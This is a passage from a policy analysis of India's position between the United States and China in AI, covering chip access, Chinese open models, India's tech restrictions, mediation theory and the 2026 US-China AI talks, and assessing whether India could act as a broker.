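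The finding about idle compute seems to conflict with other accounts. Just Security describes Indian firms as "starving for compute access", and Bhandari calls computing power India's main bottleneck. The finding and these accounts could both be right if the companies that need compute can't get access to the idle machines, or find them too old or too expensive. A firm training a large model needs thousands of recent chips connected together, so spare capacity scattered across many providers is a poor substitute.

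Rhodium Group also describes pressures that draw India toward China. Indian factories depend on Chinese inputs, and Beijing is using that dependence to obstruct India's plan to become a manufacturing alternative to China. Chinese AI developers, short of chips, had reason to rent India's spare capacity while American rules allowed it. The November rule closed much of that gap in the rules three weeks after the study appeared. Chinese models also appeal to India because Indian efforts to build frontier models from scratch have struggled.

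The opinion piece *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), first published in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bank or ministry using an American model through the internet sends every query to a company under US jurisdiction. A Chinese model with published weights can run entirely on hardware in India. The piece concludes that the Chinese option may be the more sovereign one. The June cut-off supports this view, because nobody can recall a file that India has already downloaded. India would still depend on other countries, though, because the hardware would probably contain American chips and a Chinese company could decline to publish the weights of its next version.

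The boom may not go as planned. A data centre can need 30 to 40 separate approvals. India wasted 11% of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid couldn't carry it, and data centres also need steady power at night. States granted incentives in return for jobs that Rhodium Group thinks the industry cannot supply, so local opposition over land, water and electricity could force the states to revise the terms. Lan doubts the other half of the plan, arguing that the traditional business of India's IT companies may not survive AI. Lan writes for a Chinese state outlet that has an interest in highlighting India's weaknesses, but investors have raised the same worry.

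This evidence does not fully support the conclusion that India "cannot be neutral". Promised facilities may not be built, and Rhodium Group says that how far India aligns with the United States will depend on what Washington offers: reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a serious role in allied manufacturing. India therefore still has some freedom. Joshi (2026) compares India with the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* and argues that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but dependence on the United States or China is not inevitable. Rhodium Group makes a good case that India's AI economy leans towards America, but this does not settle whether India's diplomacy must follow.

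### China: absence, bans and a thaw

India has no comparable AI partnership with China. When China founded WAICO in July 2026, the 28 other founders included Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, but not India. India does not appear to have given a public reason. Possible reasons are that WAICO is Xi's own project, that it includes India's rival Pakistan, and that India had just backed the United Nations as the right platform for consensus. A general policy of avoiding bodies with members hostile to Washington cannot explain India's absence, because India works with Russia in BRICS without difficulty. India could presumably still join later, so its absence is evidence of caution but not yet of a settled refusal.

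India has restricted Chinese technology since 2020. That April it began requiring government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it, which in practice mostly affected China. In June soldiers from the two countries fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan frontier, and 20 Indians died. India banned TikTok, WeChat and 57 other Chinese apps two weeks later and added many more over the following months. In 2021 it left the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials.

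India's policy of restricting Chinese technology firms remains in place, although ties between the two countries have improved. Rhodium Group lists India's flexible national security powers, and its record of using them against these firms, among the reasons India is valuable to Washington. But India used those powers for its own purposes. Bhandari expects that if India shuts Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei, and not at Washington's request. He also thinks Indian firms may prefer cheap Chinese hardware where they can get it.

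China can also put pressure on India. It mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and refines nearly 90%, according to India's World, and interruptions to its rare-earth magnet exports have hurt Indian car and electronics makers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in India, had sent hundreds of Chinese engineers home from its Indian plants, and Indian companies complained of delays in getting Chinese machinery. China imposed its rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs rather than to target India, but Indian factories suffered too. Pax Silica is supposed to reduce India's dependence on Chinese supplies, but this will take years because India refines less than 2% of the critical minerals it uses.

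India's relations with China have nevertheless thawed. Saheb Singh Chadha of Carnegie India describes 2020 to 2024 as their lowest point in several decades, followed by renewed engagement. Modi visited China in August 2025, and direct flights resumed that autumn. In September 2026, Xi made his first visit to India since 2019, attending the BRICS summit in New Delhi and meeting Modi. Xi's open-source AI proposal has not yet become a joint project, and the thaw has increased contact between the leaders more than cooperation on technology.

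### Dependence without obedience

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bodies | Pax Silica, AI Opportunity Partnership, GPAI | BRICS, but not WAICO |
| AI chips | Main source, under American export rules | Few available to India |
| AI models | Leading closed models, which Washington can order withdrawn | Open models that Indian firms can run themselves |
| Pressure on India | Tariffs, licensing delays, the June 2026 cut-off | Interrupted magnet supplies, delayed machinery |
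| India's own restrictions | Data rules that could burden American firms | App bans, investment screening, no role in 5G |

India has joined American technology partnerships and restricted Chinese companies. It relies much more on American suppliers for advanced AI, but more on China for physical manufacturing. Either country could therefore hurt India's technology plans, and both have recently shown how, though neither was acting mainly against India.

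India has acted more out of caution than out of loyalty to the United States. It joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, but within months it was challenging Washington over access and funding its own models. It kept buying Russian oil while American tariffs on its goods rose to 50%. Its toughest measures against Chinese technology followed a deadly border clash about five and a half years before Pax Silica began, and it would probably have kept them without American encouragement. India also hosted Xi in September and endorsed a BRICS declaration on AI, which a government that simply followed Washington probably would not have done.

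India can still talk to Beijing, although it is not in WAICO and has banned Chinese apps. Modi and Xi can meet, and both governments belong to BRICS and the G20. But a broker on export controls would need confidential information about chips or models, and China and the United States each have grounds to wonder what India would do with it. Chinese officials can see that India has promised to coordinate with the United States on investment security and sensitive technology, and American officials can see Chinese models gaining Indian supporters.

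## The arguments for and against India as a bridge

Washington and Beijing both have reason to doubt India's discretion, which would disqualify it as a mediator if mediators had to be neutral. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether they do. Even if they don't, Beijing would still have to accept India as a mediator, both powers would have to need one, and India would have to benefit from the role.

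### Does a mediator have to be neutral?

*Which Side Are You On?*, a 2003 paper by the American political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that a mediator that favours one side can be more believable to that side than a neutral one. This challenged the usual view that a mediator should have no stake in the dispute. In Kydd's model, two sides are bargaining, and one of them does not know how much the other will put up with before it fights. A mediator has some information about this and can advise the first side to concede or hold firm. The mediator can lie without penalty, so the first side has to consider why it might. A mediator that only wants to prevent conflict will always say that the opponent is determined, because concessions make conflict less likely. The first side therefore learns nothing from the warning. A mediator that shares the first side's interests would sometimes tell it to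 hold firm, so the first side can believe that mediator when it advises a concession.

For example, suppose the United States could relax a chip rule to keep China in talks on AI safety. In invented numbers, relaxing the rule would do the United States 4 units of harm and a Chinese walkout would do it 10, so the concession is worthwhile only if the risk of a walkout is above 40%. The mediator has learned in Beijing whether the risk is 20% or 70%.

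| | Risk is 20% | Risk is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| What suits the United States | Hold firm | Concede |
| Advice from a mediator that only wants to save the talks | Concede | Concede |
| Advice from a mediator that bears half of each American loss | Hold firm | Concede |

Only the last mediator is worth listening to. It can also want the talks to survive for its own reasons, as long as it values them at no more than 5 extra units. Above that, it would recommend a concession even at 20%, and Washington would have no reason to believe it.

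The Kosovo war of 1999 fits the model well. Russia had opposed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, so when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin pressed President Slobodan Milošević to accept terms, Milošević could not dismiss him as a spokesman for NATO. Burcu Savun's 2008 statistical study of international mediation, *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success*, also gives the model some support. It found that mediators did better when they knew more about the parties and when they were biased.

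By this logic, India could still act as a bridge even if Rhodium Group is right that it cannot be neutral. Its ties to the United States and rivalry with China should make it more credible in Washington. India has fought China on their border and usually benefits from American pressure on Beijing, so American officials would have reason to take it seriously if it told them a restriction had gone too far. The same ties would hurt India's credibility in Beijing. If India warned that Washington would not give way, Chinese officials could easily assume it was passing on an American message.

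Even in Washington, India's credibility would depend on the subject. Indian data-centre owners lose potential Chinese customers under the November chip rule, so India would look self-interested if it asked for the rule to be relaxed. India would also need to know what Beijing would accept, and Beijing has little reason to confide in it.

Kydd's later work is less encouraging for India. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) deals with a different problem, in which each side fears that the other will exploit its cooperation. A strongly biased mediator is less useful in this case, because the other side has little reason to believe its assurances about its friend. Much of the US-China problem on AI safety looks like this. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. India might therefore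 help with a dispute over how far one side will go on chips, but is poorly placed to vouch for American good faith on safety.

### Would Beijing accept India?

Hu Zhiyong, who directs the Center for Indian Studies at Zhejiang International Studies University, expresses the most direct Chinese scepticism. He told the Global Times, in the September article by Deng, that differences in technological capability and lingering political mistrust could keep AI cooperation from leading to concrete projects. He bases this view on India's record of subjecting Chinese technology and investment to security reviews.

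Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, was more hopeful in the same article, on commercial grounds. He argued that India has many software developers and a large market but weaker infrastructure and manufacturing, so its companies could adapt Chinese open-source models instead of starting from scratch. Some Indians agree. Mahendra Swarup, a venture capitalist who used to lead India's venture capital association, called the two countries' AI capabilities complementary in an interview, *China and India face considerable scope for cooperation* (Chu, 2026). *Indian experts highlight AI, maritime cooperation with China* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Indian military experts at a Beijing security forum in September spoke in favour of working with China on AI governance.

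Chinese state media carried all of these opinions while relations with India were improving. Hu's doubts are more informative than the optimism because they went against the prevailing mood. Investors like Swarup also stand to gain if India opens further to Chinese money.

More importantly, these people were discussing cooperation between China and India. China could supply India with models and still not want it involved in talks with the United States. Accepting India as a mediator might also require less friendship than working with it on a joint AI project. China accepted India's role with Korean War prisoners in 1953 because the task was narrow and both sides wanted it done. Beijing would more easily accept India in a similarly narrow AI role, such as hosting a technical meeting, than as a mediator on chips.

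Beijing also seems to think it is bargaining from strength, which would leave it little need for India to argue its case. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attribute Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined it in WAICO. They also expect further American controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

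### Do Washington and Beijing need a go-between?

The US and China talked about AI directly in 2026. They had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart the talks, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the agreement.

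American officials wanted a dedicated round of AI talks with China before Xi's September visit to Washington, and a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. Instead, after several delays, AI became one item in trade talks between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. At that meeting, on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry counted the exchange as the first AI dialogue held within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

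The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The US and Chinese governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the Chinese version of the announcement. The governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue.

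Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

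Direct contact between the US and China weakens the argument for a broker. Their leaders meet often, and their officials have a forum that India had no visible part in creating. Both sides seem to prefer direct talks, and China's foreign policy establishment treats them as the main route. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports the official line, and a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls the long-term prospects promising.

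Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay's 2010 paper *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* finds that a mediator who only passes on what the parties say cannot improve on direct talks when each side is hiding how much it would sacrifice. The parties have the same reasons to bluff to the mediator as to each other. India would need information or leverage of its own to make a difference.

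Supporters of a go-between can reply that the direct talks have little substance. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the American think tank Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those. The political truce is also fragile. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington threatened it.

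These are real gaps, but India is not an obvious way to fill them. American and Chinese engineers could draft incident criteria themselves or with help from a technical body. India could host them, but that would be convening rather than brokering. A broker might have most to do on export controls, but the two sides kept these out of September's AI talks, and a third country cannot easily force a subject onto the agenda when one of the powers wants it kept off.

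The argument for a go-between would become much stronger if the direct channel between the United States and China collapsed. In 1971, when the two countries had no diplomatic relations, Pakistan carried messages between them and helped to arrange Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing. Pakistan was useful because it had good relations with both governments, and they needed its help less once they could talk directly. India's relations with China are much worse than Pakistan's were then, so the two powers might still choose a different go-between.

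### Does the role serve India?

Harsh Pant (2026), vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, makes the most ambitious case for India as a bridge. He is one of the few analysts to put India between the American and Chinese models of AI as well as between North and South. In this "third way", India would apply strategic autonomy to AI and also speak up for regions that rich countries' forums neglect. Pant bases his case on India's more than three million AI professionals, its large start-up sector and its use of AI in public services. He also argues that countries that get involved early have more influence over new norms.

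Pant published this in the week of the February summit, before its results were known, and he acknowledged that India has serious weaknesses. It has modest computing capacity, depends on foreign chips and has yet to prove that it can regulate AI coherently at home. He warned that India might raise expectations it cannot meet. These weaknesses matter less for a country that convenes talks than for one that offers developing nations an alternative to American and Chinese technology.

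The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article from July, argues that by staying out of WAICO India risks isolation and a loss of influence over international norms. It also criticises India's passive approach to technology alliances. "Isolation" seems too strong for a country that two months later hosted Xi and the other BRICS leaders. But staying out could weaken India's claim to lead the Global South, since WAICO's founders come mainly from there. If WAICO starts to hand out training, models and computing power, India will have no vote on who gets them. Joining would give India a vote, but it would also lend support to an institution that China founded and hosts.

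India could instead lead developing countries, the alternative role with the most expert support. In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, a brief from ISAS in Singapore, Karthik Nachiappan (2026) sees this as a central aim of Indian policy. India has begun some practical work, including a project with Italy and Kenya on ways for African countries to adopt AI under their own control. At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for trustworthy AI, according to The Asia Group. This role does not depend on relations between Washington and Beijing, but it does require money and follow-through. Nachiappan warns that AI summits tend to produce ambitious pledges with uneven results.

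A coalition of middle powers would give India partners to share the burden. The Indian newspaper The Hindu argued for something like this in a September editorial, which BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation* summarises. The editorial said joint BRICS projects could open avenues for middle powers and open-source AI could reduce dependence on unpredictable American policy. China's place in BRICS weakens this argument. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs, an Indian technology policy group, cautioned in an article that Deng cites that moving from Western suppliers to others would not amount to sovereignty. A coalition that left out both the United States and China would avoid this problem, but its members would still buy most of their chips from American companies.

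Open alignment with the United States would probably get India the best technology soonest. The Asia Group sees India's current position as hedging, citing its mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia outside Pax Silica. Giving up that hedge would make sense if alignment guaranteed access, but the June cut-off also hit American customers, so loyalty to the United States would not have prevented it. Nachiappan worries most about asymmetric dependence, in which India needs American chips, cloud services and models more than the United States needs India. He recommends that India widen its range of partners and use its market as leverage.

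Brokering is a worse choice than these options because it would use up India's goodwill in Washington and Beijing, and its successes would often have to stay secret. If India led developing countries instead, it would gain public credit and customers for its digital systems. It could still carry an occasional message between the two powers if both asked, without building its AI diplomacy around that role.

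### What surveys and experts can settle

Surveys provide little evidence about India as a mediator. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. About nine in ten Indians trusted their own country to do it, but Pew did not ask people elsewhere about India.

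In a 2023 survey, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people which partner they would prefer as a hedge against US-China rivalry. About 11% chose India, twice the share of a year earlier but well behind the EU at 43% and Japan at 27%. The survey covered hedging rather than mediation, and it predates India's AI summit. Still, the results suggest that experts in a region India courts do not think of it first when they want a third option.

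Expert opinion is most useful on India's capabilities. Pant in New Delhi and Nachiappan in Singapore both describe a country that depends on foreign technology and has not yet shown that it can keep its summit promises. Scholars are guessing when they say whether Beijing would accept India as a bridge, because the answer depends on the private views of a small leadership. The mediation studies mostly concern wars and armed crises, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Whether India should accept the drawbacks of the role depends partly on what Indians want from their foreign policy, which specialists cannot decide for them. A request from Washington and Beijing for India's help would be better evidence than any of these opinions, but neither government appears to have made one publicly.
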